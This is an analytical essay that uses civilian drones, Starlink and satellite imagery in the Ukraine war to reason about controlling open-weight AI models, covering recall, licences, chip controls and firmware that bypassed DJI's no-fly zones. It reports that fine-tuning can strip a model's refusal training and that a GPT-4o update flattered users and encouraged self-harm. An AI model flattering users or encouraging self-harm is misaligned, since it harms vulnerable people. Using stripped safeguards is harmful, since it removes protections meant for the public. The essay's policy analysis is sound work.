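# Civilian Technology on the Ukrainian Battlefield as a Guide to Controlling Open-Weight AI Models

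## Civilian products in war and open-weight models: what is being compared

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies in Ukraine have fought with products designed for photographers, households and businesses, and several of the companies that make them have tried to limit this use. Their experience bears on two questions about any capable civilian product: how soon after going on the market it reaches the battlefield, and whether its maker can still limit its use there. Both questions now arise for AI models that anyone can download and run. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) note in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that the US and Chinese militaries reportedly use the Llama models, which the American company Meta released for general use.

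### Three civilian technologies

Consumer drones are small battery-powered aircraft with a stabilised camera and an autopilot that does most of the flying. The Chinese company DJI holds about 70 per cent of the world market. Soldiers in Ukraine call any drone of this kind a Mavic, after DJI's folding model, and use them to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. First-person-view (FPV) drones come from racing, and the pilot steers by live video through goggles. An FPV drone with a warhead attached usually makes one flight.

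Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The customer sets up a small dish, which connects to one of thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine in the first days of the invasion, and hospitals, headquarters and drone crews came to depend on it. Ukrainian forces also use Starshield, SpaceX's version for government and military customers.

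Commercial satellite images are photographs and radar pictures that private operators sell to farmers, newspapers and governments. An army without its own spy satellites can buy the same images. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity used public donations to buy the army access to a satellite operated by ICEYE, a Finnish radar-imaging company.

Technologies like these are dual-use. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms and export control now commonly use it for any technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it also covers well-meant technology with a harmful secondary use, and Righetti and Boulanin adopt that broad sense. The arms-control sense suits the war in Ukraine better, because the broad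 sense comes close to treating military use as a wrong. A Ukrainian crew that directs artillery with a holiday camera may be acting against the manufacturer's wishes, yet many people would want it to succeed. Whether a manufacturer's limit on use worked is therefore a separate question from whether it should have.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A finished AI model of the kind behind chatbots is largely a very big file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing models in tiers, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. They hold what the model has learned. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers over and over on examples until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*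 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer can do it.

Developers decide who can access a model, and Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. It begins with models no outsider can use, followed by models that people reach through an app or through an API, a channel by which other software sends requests and receives answers. Some developers also let customers adapt a model through the API. All but the fully private models in this range are hosted: the weights stay on the provider's servers, and only requests and answers cross the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That download is what matters for control. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates their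 openness, since most developers keep back the training data and code, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, cut a customer off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do all this because every request passes through machines it runs. Requests to a downloaded copy do not, so the developer loses each of these powers over that copy and may never learn that it exists. The difference is a little smaller than the list suggests, because hosts have a narrow view of what customers do with the answers, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A request to translate a page, for example, looks much the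 same from a staff officer as from a student.

Users of an open-weight model gain control that the developer gives up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats an earlier list of five properties that distinguish these models: more people can access them, users can customise them more, users can adapt and run them locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor use. An army that will not send its plans to a foreign company's servers has reason to want such a model.

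Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. The new data can be tiny compared with the original training set. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, and an army might fine-tune one on its field manuals. Fine-tuning can also remove what the developer added on purpose, including the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. Tse and colleagues, in their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets accidentally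 weakened a model's safety training. Safeguards need to be removed only once, because whoever does it can share the altered model file.

Two OpenAI models show how recall differs between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch. Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from sharing sites a significant barrier to many casual users, though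 a motivated user can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

Someone who has an open-weight model's file may still be unable to use it. The largest models need substantial computing power and technical skill to run and fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals but much less so about armies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented cloud machines also depends on the cloud provider, which can close the account even though it had no part in making the model.

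### Where a control can act

A control on use can act in four places: the product, a service the vendor runs, the sale, or the parts. Many colour photocopiers have a control in the product, which stops them when they detect a banknote. Such a control travels with the machine and needs no connection to the maker, but the person it is meant to restrain has possession of it. A bank can block a stolen card through its service because each payment needs the bank's approval, even though the thief still has the card. A shop assistant who asks for proof of age applies a control at the sale, which does not stop a customer from handing the bottle to a younger friend outside. Pharmacies in many countries apply a control on parts when they limit how much of certain cold remedies one customer can buy, because illegal drug makers use the active ingredient to produce methamphetamine.

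The products that soldiers use in Ukraine have been subject to each type of control. For example, DJI built no-fly zones into its drones' software years before the 2022 invasion, and under the wartime Starlink whitelist, SpaceX refuses connection to unregistered terminals. For AI, the most prominent control on parts is the US restriction on exports of advanced chips.

Where a control is located often matters more than what its rule says. Geofencing, for example, means switching a function off, or refusing service, inside a defined area. On a drone, the geofence is software that the owner carries around, while on Starlink it is a setting in a network that SpaceX operates, so the owner of the dish never has possession of it. The same rule could therefore present a soldier with entirely different problems.

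Righetti and Boulanin list options for researchers who want to release work openly without inviting misuse. These include versions with reduced functions, geofencing, anti-tamper mechanisms, access for vetted users only, staged release and licence terms. Most fit easily under one of the four places, but licence terms are harder to classify. Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker, prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots, and buyers agree to this at the sale. Enforcing the prohibition afterwards requires either a court that can act against the buyer or a technical control somewhere else.

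A vendor-side control is one that the maker or operator imposes. Governments can intervene at the same points, most often on sales and parts, and can also order a vendor to act, so it may be hard for outsiders to tell whose control it is. Jamming and other enemy countermeasures are a separate category, even when they affect a drone in the same way.

The table sets out where someone could act on each technology, whether or not anyone has tried.

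| Technology | Inside the product | In a service the vendor runs | At the sale | On parts and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drones | Flight software, including no-fly zones | Activation, user accounts, software updates | Dealers, export rules, sales halts | Motors, batteries, cameras, flight controllers |
| Starlink | Software in the terminal | The network that carries all traffic | Terminal sales and subscriptions | Electronics in the terminal |
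| Commercial satellite images | Reduced detail in the image | Online archive, orders for new images | Customer checks, licences, resale terms | Satellites and their sensors |
| Open-weight models | Choice of training data, refusal training | None for a downloaded copy | Download page, licence terms, staged release | Chips for running and fine-tuning |

Under this scheme, a hosted AI model resembles Starlink because neither works without its operator, while an open-weight model is more like a drone the buyer already has. Satellite imagery fits both categories, because the operator keeps control of the camera but the buyer can copy a delivered image as easily as a set of weights.

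### Kinds of evidence

Companies know better than anyone what they have switched on or off, but they also want to satisfy customers, regulators and governments. This gives them reason to publicize a limit and be vague about its failures. Their accounts can also change quickly. On 14 October 2026, after Ukrainian officials complained that SpaceX was limiting Starlink, the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the US government was responsible, as Jewett (2026) reported in *Musk Says U.S. Government is in Control of Starlink Speeds*. Ten days later, Musk said that SpaceX itself had throttled the service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) compares the two accounts. In the later one, SpaceX had merely enforced its terms and closed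 a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. When limits were again in force in November, SpaceX representatives attributed them to technical issues, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Such statements are good evidence of what a company was willing to admit on a given day. Admissions deserve more weight than denials because they usually go against the company's interests.

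AI developers' tests of their own models belong in the same class. OpenAI reported that versions of its gpt-oss models fine-tuned for harm did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues cite this result and mark it with an asterisk, as they do every source from an AI company.

Captured equipment is harder to dispute. A Starlink terminal bolted to a downed drone proves that someone put it there, but not how common the practice was, and each army chooses which wrecks to show. After a strike on Russian-held Starobilsk in 2026, Russian sources displayed the remains of a small Starlink terminal among the wreckage to support their claim that Ukraine had steered the drones by satellite. Soldiers may also have used a modification for weeks before the enemy recovered an example, so any estimate of how long a control lasted that relies on the first documented bypass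 will tend to be too long. The problem is worse with AI models, because a fine-tuned model on an army's own servers leaves no wreckage for the other side to recover.

Soldiers notice effects first but are badly placed to identify causes. In The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), Ukrainian forces described connections dropping out for 10 to 20 seconds and missions they had to cancel, but the reason for the limits remained unclear. To soldiers, a deliberate limit can look just like jamming or a fault. Those who find a way round a control also have reason to keep quiet about it, so the methods reporters hear about may already be becoming less useful.

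The governments at war speak to several audiences at once, including the vendors. *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, a statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, presents the whitelist as the only technical solution to Russian drones that fly on Starlink, and writes "russia" in lowercase throughout. It is reliable evidence of what Ukraine decided, but poor evidence of how well the measure worked. Such claims become more useful when a party with different interests confirms part of them. According to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026), Ukraine's president announced on 12 November 2026 that the limits had returned, when public pressure on SpaceX plainly suited Kyiv. Three days later RBC-Ukraine carried SpaceX's explanation, in which the company conceded that the restrictions existed and disputed only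 the reason for them. That the limits existed in November is therefore about as well established as anything in this record, but their cause is still uncertain.

Successful controls are the hardest to document because nobody films a drone that stays on the ground or interviews a buyer who gives up when a dealer asks for papers. Published accounts therefore over-represent cases where controls were defeated. Secrecy on both sides hides other such cases completely, and there is no good way to tell which distortion is larger.

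## How consumer drones became weapons, and how fast

Soldiers and militants were using hobby drones eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2013 DJI launched the Phantom, a quadcopter (four-rotor drone) that let beginners film steady video from the air. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) recounts how the Islamic State used drones in 2014 to scout Tabqa, a major Syrian air base, before capturing it. The group also used drones to direct mortar and artillery fire and to guide vehicle bombs. Russia sent forces into eastern Ukraine, also in 2014, and Ukrainian volunteers founded Aerorozvidka in response, a civilian group that flew reconnaissance for the army. The front there hardly moved for most of the next eight years. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, describes it as a testing ground where Ukrainians, and then Russians, tried out small militarised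 drones. Any estimate of how fast soldiers adapted consumer drones therefore depends on whether it counts from 2014 or 2022.

### Scouting and directing artillery

Quadcopters let small units see beyond the next tree line. In the Russian army, the artillery controlled most of the military drones, so ordinary infantry had to find their own. Drone crews could also watch where shells landed and help correct the next salvo. The most important use of commercial drones was making unguided artillery more accurate, according to *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

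The early Ukrainian drone crews included specialised units, soldiers who had bought their own quadcopters, and volunteers who drove to the front and attached themselves to a nearby unit. Nobody formally commanded these volunteers, and soldiers called them "feral" or "wild" teams. Many flew better than the troops they joined. By summer 2022 Aerorozvidka reportedly had 50 teams making about 300 flights a day. The government encouraged the volunteers, and in July 2022 it started the Army of Drones, a programme that raised donations, bought drones, and cut taxes and import restrictions on key components.

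The Russian Ministry of Defence discouraged soldiers from getting their own quadcopters. In *The role of drones in Russia's Ukraine invasion*, a podcast interview from spring 2022, the analyst Samuel Bendett pointed out that the ministry had been talking about issuing them since 2019. Troops obtained them anyway, with help from volunteer networks that Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024) traces to Telegram. At the end of September 2022 the ministry relented and announced that newly mobilised men could bring their own.

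Sensor records show roughly how long the Russians took to catch up. Edgesource, an American company, had four devices in Ukraine that detect consumer drones and locate their pilots. These picked up 2,624 different Ukrainian DJI drones and 284 Russian ones between June and December 2022, and 3,901 Ukrainian and 3,817 Russian between October 2022 and March 2023. CNAS, which published the data, concluded that Ukraine's nine-to-one lead had essentially disappeared by early 2023, about a year after the invasion. Four sensors cover a small stretch of a very long front, the two periods overlap, and a few Russian units moving into range could have shifted the ratio. But other observers had noticed the same change, so the direction is probably right even if the ratios are not.

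### Greenwood's count of filmed cases

The best-known attempt to document small drones in the war's first year is a spreadsheet that Faine Greenwood, a researcher on civilian drones, began when the invasion started. Greenwood collected cases largely from videos on social media and recorded, where possible, the type of drone, who flew it, why and where. In the interview with Bendett, about two months into the war, Greenwood said they had expected a modest number of incidents and were surprised to have found hundreds. By March 2023 the total had passed 1,000, according to NPR's *A Chinese drone for hobbyists plays a crucial role* (2023). Greenwood could identify the drone in half of the cases, and DJI had made more than half of the drones identified.

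DJI's share is easy to overstate. The drone was identified in only half of the cases, and DJI made more than half of those, so at least a quarter of all cases are known to have involved a DJI drone. Familiar models are probably also the easiest to recognise, which would inflate DJI's share of the identified cases. Not all of the 1,000 cases were attacks, because Greenwood also logged journalists' footage and appeals for donated drones.

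The videos are a skewed sample. A crew that loses its drone on the first flight has little to post, and successful strikes help Ukrainian aid groups raise money for more drones, as NPR reports. The spreadsheet is therefore good evidence that consumer drones were in use all over the country within weeks, and for a wide range of tasks, but not of how often they worked. The count kept rising after April 2022, when DJI suspended sales to both countries.

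### Dropped grenades and FPV drones

A drone that can hover above a trench can also drop explosives into it. The Islamic State developed release mechanisms for grenades, mortar shells and home-made explosives, and in early 2017 one of its drones dropped a munition on Iraqi security forces. The attack probably killed or wounded one soldier, and the US military largely played it down, according to *The Coming Wave of Wartime Drone Expertise* (Mills, Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine, 2025). In 2018 a commercial drone bombed trenches that Russian-backed separatists held near the Sea of Azov. By February 2022 Aerorozvidka had its own eight-rotor drone, built from commercial parts, that could carry up to four grenades.

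Within the first year, crews on both sides were dropping grenades from DJI drones. Some Russian crews flew two drones together, one watching while the other released the weapon, so the pilot could correct the aim. The drones carried only a light explosive, travelled about 8 kilometres, stayed up for less than an hour and were poorly suited to attacking moving vehicles. To drop a grenade accurately, they came down to between 70 and 100 metres, where a competent rifleman could hit them.

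First-person-view (FPV) drones could catch a vehicle. Loitering munitions, military weapons that circle over an area until the operator picks a target for them to dive on, could do the same job, but Ukraine had few of them, and the small American Switchblade 300 cost at least $6,000. Volunteers could assemble an FPV racing drone for $400 to $700, and its powerful motors lifted a heavier charge than most camera drones could carry. CNAS dates the first recorded Ukrainian FPV strike to July 2022, when a pilot flew one through the doorway of a house. Hobby pilots already knew how to fly these drones. In May 2021, a Ukrainian had flown what appears to have been a racing drone low over Russian positions near Donetsk to film them.

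FPV drones are hard to fly. Ukraine trained its pilots for a month, and only 60 to 70 per cent passed. Operators conceded that the drones succeeded less often than proper anti-tank weapons, but the drones hit their targets about half the time and were cheap enough to send in numbers. Russian volunteers copied the idea and set up their own factories. In the summer of 2023, about a year after that first recorded strike, Russian forces relied heavily on FPV drones to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive. By the time CNAS wrote, Ukrainians were making thousands of the drones a month and Russian volunteers tens of thousands.

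### Jamming and the answers to it

Every drone described so far needs a radio link, and the Russian army had invested heavily in jamming before the war. In spring 2023, Ukrainian soldiers in Bakhmut reported losing control of their quadcopters after only 500 metres. Some feared that commercial drones were finished as a battlefield tool. A senior Ukrainian official attributed half of the country's drone losses to electronic attack.

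Both sides first responded to jamming by buying more drones. Hardening a quadcopter against jamming was expensive and might not work, and the average Ukrainian one survived only three flights anyway. In spring 2024 Ukrainian units began large-scale use of military versions of two open-source programs that hobbyists use to control their drones. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) notes that the new versions ran on the same cheap civilian electronics as before. The control link became much harder to jam, so Russian forces had to switch to jamming the video signal, which still troubles Ukrainian crews. Russian engineers have since recovered the Ukrainian software and studied it for their own use.

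With fibre-optic control, the pilot steers and receives video through a thin cable that the drone unrolls behind it, so radio jammers cannot interfere. Makers began introducing the method around mid-2024. By mid-2025 a range of 10 to 20 kilometres was standard, though the cable added at least $200 to the price and its weight reduced the load the drone could carry. Ukrainian engineers told Schwennesen and colleagues that they put electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool, where Russians pack explosive. Other designers use onboard software that can finish an attack after the link to the pilot breaks.

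### Long-range drones from commercial parts

Ukraine began the war with almost no means of hitting targets deep inside Russia. In June 2022 two drones struck an oil refinery at Novoshakhtinsk, just across the border. One analysis identified them as a modified Chinese model sold on Alibaba for $5,000 to $10,000. Kyiv usually denied such attacks, so it is often unclear who built the early drones. By mid-2023 Ukraine had several long-range types of its own. The BBC counted 190 drone attacks in Russia and Crimea between January and 2 September that year.

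Ukraine made a similar conversion for use at sea. A small black boat that washed up in Crimea in early October 2022 turned out to be a jet ski that Ukraine had turned into a remote-controlled weapon. As of early 2024, CNAS had seen no Russian attempt to copy it, which was rare in this war.

Russia initially bought its long-range drones ready-made. Its first reported strikes with the Iranian Shahed-136, a military design that relies heavily on commercial components, came in September 2022. CNAS put the cost of one at $20,000 to $30,000, but *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), a paper from Carleton University, cites a report that Russia originally paid $200,000 each. That price helps explain why Russia wanted a factory at home, and it now makes the drones itself under a deal with Iran. Russia launched more than 1,600 of them between September 2022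 and August 2023. In June 2025 alone, it launched a record 5,337 drones of this type, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting.

### Engineers at the front

In peacetime, an army tells a manufacturer what it wants and waits years for it, but Ukrainian units mostly skip that process. When Schwennesen and colleagues visited a strike unit's workshop in January 2026, technicians were assembling drones from the products of a scattered network of volunteers, start-ups and independent engineers. The technicians fit the explosive, watch what fails in combat and tell the designers. Many of these contacts are informal, some are between relatives, and much of the conversation happens in closed chat groups. Crews also increasingly ask AI language tools for help with configuration problems.

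*Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Ukraine passed purchasing authority down to individual units, so the people who fly a drone can also decide to order more of it. *Civil Society as Arms Producer* (Zarembo and Csernatoni, 2024) compiles a database of Ukrainian drone makers that includes non-profit groups as well as companies.

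Estimates of how long this cycle takes range from a week to six months, partly because people are timing different things. Schwennesen and colleagues put the average innovation cycle at six months. Fried (2025) says in a Hudson Institute memo, *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, that communication, navigation and flight software needs updating every four to six weeks to keep ahead of jamming. The founder of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian drone maker that competes with European arms companies, claims that Ukrainian firms improve their products weekly, while the European companies take three to five years to certify a minor upgrade. Working this fast also means that units change weapons just before using them and skip most of the testing and legal review that an army would normally require.

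Russia has similar engineers, but its army listens to them less readily. In 2023 a small Russian laboratory developed an encrypted radio link for drones, before Ukraine had deployed its own at scale. According to its developer, Russian procurement officials mocked it. They kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainians learned to disarm those drones in flight. Private drone schools have filled part of the gap. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that trainees at these schools test new models extensively and that their complaints reach the makers.

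### Molniya, from garage to mass production

The Molniya ("lightning") is a home-made design that the Russian state did adopt. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first examples in garage workshops from foam, plywood and commercial electronics. They wanted a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that could replace costlier loitering munitions and would be hard to stop with sanctions. Reports of its use in battle first appeared in May 2024. According to Russian military bloggers, the government then paid for more manufacturing capacity, and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of serial production.

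The first Molniya model flew 30 to 40 kilometres with a charge of several kilograms. A twin-engined version followed with a range of up to 80 kilometres, and then a reconnaissance version with a satellite link, reportedly Starlink. The basic drone reportedly cost about $300 at first, and the version with better cameras and the satellite link about $5,000. The Lancet, a loitering munition from the established Russian manufacturer ZALA, costs about $50,000 by the estimate Bondar uses. In September 2025, sixteen months after the first sightings, reports put launches of the twin-engined Molniya at about 2,200, against roughly 400 for the Lancet.

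Bondar infers from this that in Russia, amateurs generally do the experimenting and the state pays only for what has already worked in combat. The contrast with Kronshtadt Group, a flagship Russian drone company, supports the argument. Kronshtadt had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but no evidence has appeared that it fielded any, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Still, the Molniya's sixteen months are the time one successful project took, and most of the hundreds of other garage projects never got state money. Much of the evidence on the Molniya also comes from Russian bloggers and press, who had strong reasons to celebrate a home-made weapon.

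### How many drones

No one has published production figures that are counted the same way for the whole war. In 2022 most small drones came from shops, so there was little production to count, and for 2023 the rate of loss is a better guide. Later figures come mainly from Ukrainian officials. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A month earlier he had forecast the same number for the whole of 2026 (Kostenko, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives a figure of 8–9 million for FPV drones alone, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives one for long-range models.

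| Period | Figure | Reported by | From a warring party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost a month | CNAS, citing the British think tank RUSI | No |
| Late 2023 | FPV drones made a month: thousands in Ukraine, tens of thousands in Russia | CNAS | Unclear |
| 2024 | 20,000 drones a month delivered to Ukrainian troops | Fried | Probably Ukraine |
| Late 2025 | 200,000 a month delivered to Ukrainian troops | Fried | Probably Ukraine |
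| 2026 | 10 million drones of all types, with a target of 20 million a year | Struck-Feshchenko; Kostenko | Ukraine |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million FPV drones | RBC-Ukraine | Ukraine |
| August 2026 | 300 long-range drones a day, with a plan for 1,000 | Militarnyi | Ukraine |
| By 2030 | Russian target of 130,000 large drones a year | Bondar | Russia |

Headlines can exaggerate even the official numbers. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports an announcement that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 per cent, and it covers only one agency's deliveries, not the country's output. The agency had also signed contracts for 5.5 times as many drones as a year before.

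The Ukrainian figures are at least consistent with each other. If deliveries of 200,000 a month in 2025 grew 3.7 times, they would now run at about 740,000 a month, or nearly 9 million a year. But all these numbers probably come from the same government, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The same check is impossible for Russia, because the only official number here is a target for large drones, most of which would not be the kind that dominates the front.

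### How fast was it?

The Russians needed about a year to match Ukraine's use of consumer drones and about a year to field FPV drones in quantity. The contest over jamming moved at a similar pace, from the crisis in Bakhmut in spring 2023 to the new control software in spring 2024. This is very fast by the standards of arms procurement, and it happened even though Russian official channels often got in the way.

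Armies had been slow to adopt consumer drones until then. Irregular fighters were scouting with drones about a year after the Phantom went on sale, and the Islamic State was dropping bombs from them by early 2017. Yet grenade-dropping remained a small-scale technique for five more years, even in eastern Ukraine, where both sides had drones and were at war. The limits of early products explain some of the delay, since the first Phantom had a control range of 300 metres, which kept its pilot very close to the enemy. The rest seems to have depended on need and organisation. Russian soldiers had used DJI drones in exercises in 2018, but the defence ministry was still obstructing the purchase of quadcopters four years later, in the middle of a war. On this evidence, a product's release date is a poor guide to when an army will use it in large numbers. Once one side in a major war does so, the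 other follows within about a year.

### Drone skills outside the two armies

Militants and criminals were using armed drones before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In August 2018 a drone exploded over a street in Caracas during a speech by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, injuring several soldiers. The government called it an assassination attempt. Drones also dropped bombs on a prison in Ecuador that year, and drug cartels in Mexico and rebels in Myanmar used armed drones too. The damage was usually limited. The Islamic State's drones caused alarm and delayed operations in Iraq, but American jamming largely countered them.

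Mills and colleagues, three serving US officers, expect the war to change this. When Russia and Ukraine demobilise, they argue, thousands or tens of thousands of people who can design, build and fly armed drones will return to civilian life, and some will sell what they know. Nobody can test this forecast until the fighting ends. Some expertise has already spread through governments. Ukrainian special forces have allegedly used armed drones against Russian-aligned forces in Mali, Sudan and Syria, and Mills and colleagues think Russia may be advising drone programmes in China and North Korea.

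Much of the knowledge needed to build drones is public. IWPR notes that a simple search turns up free Ukrainian courses, which some families take together in the evening. Experienced pilots are harder to find, and the Mexican cartels have looked for them at home. They have created a rank for drone operators, the *dronero*, and one cartel recruited a national guard member who had overseen her agency's drone programme.

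## Controls on drones: no-fly zones, tracking signals, sales halts and parts

Most of the consumer drones in Ukraine left the factory with software that limited where they could fly and showed the authorities who was flying them. After the invasion, DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, and governments tried to cut off the supply of parts. All four controls failed, in different ways, to keep the drones out of the war.

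### No-fly zones

DJI introduced its no-fly zones in 2013, before most countries had rules for hobby drones. The drone compares its satellite position with a map of restricted places (Fortune, 2015). *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) analysed DJI's software and found that this map is stored on the drone, where its flight computer checks it. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off. A drone that reached the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered. If it somehow got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only steer it sideways.

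A drone's map of no-fly zones was only as current as the owner's last update. After a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company released an update that closed Washington to its drones and put no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. Most owners did not have to install it, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). DJI later made updates mandatory. In 2017 it used the system against combatants by closing most of Iraq and Syria to its drones, according to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*. It is hard to establish whether this grounded any Islamic State drones, because American jammers were also targeting them.

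By June 2017 a Russian company was openly selling modifications that let DJI drones fly in no-fly zones, according to The Verge's *DJI drones can get past no-fly zones*. This first documented commercial bypass came within four years of the zones' introduction. A working bypass probably existed earlier, since someone had to develop the product before selling it.

Russia's security services seem to have depended on no-fly zones. In February 2016, ships near Russian and Crimean ports began reporting positions at airports, often dozens of kilometres away. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), by the American non-profit research group C4ADS, counted 9,883 such cases by November 2018, affecting 1,311 vessels. False satellite signals had misled the ships' receivers, but C4ADS concluded that the transmitters were aimed at commercial drones. A drone that receives an airport's coordinates lands or turns back.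 The false signals often coincided with visits by President Vladimir Putin. When he opened the bridge to Crimea on 15 May 2018, at least 24 ships anchored nearby reported that they were at Anapa Airport, more than 65 kilometres away. Atherton (2019) points out in *Did Russia spoof coastal GPS to protect Putin from drones* that a modified drone could ignore the signals, but they still reduced the number of drones that bodyguards had to worry about.

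Four days into the invasion, the drone news site DroneXL (2022) suggested that Russia might get DJI, through the Chinese government, to impose a no-fly zone over the whole of Ukraine. It also noted that ways to bypass such a zone were already on sale, the most effective from a Russian company. In March DJI itself offered to impose a zone, which would have grounded the defenders' drones as well as the invaders' if it had worked. Hollister, in *DJI drones, Ukraine, and Russia*, explained that this would achieve little because pilots could decline the update and software that disabled the zones already existed. DJI conceded that the measure was not foolproof, and it seems never to have carried it out.

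### The Russian firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device, and the best-documented modified firmware of the war is "1001", which the Russian volunteer group Russian Hackers for the Front released for DJI's Mavic 3 in the summer of 2023. It removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, let the drone fly without satellite positioning, and turned off the signal that identifies a drone and its pilot. Nobody could restore the original software afterwards. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that converted drones can also carry larger batteries.

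The group claimed 100,000 conversions by August 2024 and 200,000 by March 2025, and its service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Samuel Bendett, who analyses Russian drones, doubted the group's figures and said nobody could verify them. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* finds them plausible, because they amount to one or two drones a day for each of the more than 400 centres. The group had an interest in reporting a large number, but even a much smaller one would mean that removing DJI's limits had become routine.

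The volunteers then tried to control their own firmware. They did not publish it, and the centres installed it from laptops that received updates from the group's servers. Shakirov thinks they wanted to keep it from Russian civilians and the Ukrainians, but copies reportedly leaked now and then. In mid-2025 unknown attackers broke into the servers, and the group told the centres to stop using the laptops. Shakirov estimated that the Russians lost 500 to 560 conversions for each day of the pause. The group found no sign that the attackers had altered the firmware, so drones already converted could keep flying.

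### Why DJI replaced the blocks with warnings

By then DJI had begun to remove the zones itself. In January 2024 it started replacing them with official maps of restricted airspace in ten European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). A pilot who approaches an airport there now sees a warning in the app and decides whether to continue.

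DJI argued that the law had caught up. Regulators had made operators responsible for where they fly, and in ten years none had required manufacturers to build in no-fly zones. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the zones were "never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong." The zones also hindered legitimate flights. About half of the urban area of the United States lies in controlled airspace, so a roofer inspecting a house might need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and then from DJI, which kept staff on duty around the clock to handle requests. DJI's director of public safety described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when rescuers had no time for paperwork. DroneXL (2025) noted that DJI could not point to a death caused by such delays.

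Welsh's remark is consistent with the evidence from Ukraine, though by 2025 DJI also had a reason to play down what it was removing. DJI now insists that the system was always for education and never for enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with software that landed drones against the pilot's wishes, or with DJI's use of the system in Iraq and Syria and its offer to do the same in Ukraine.

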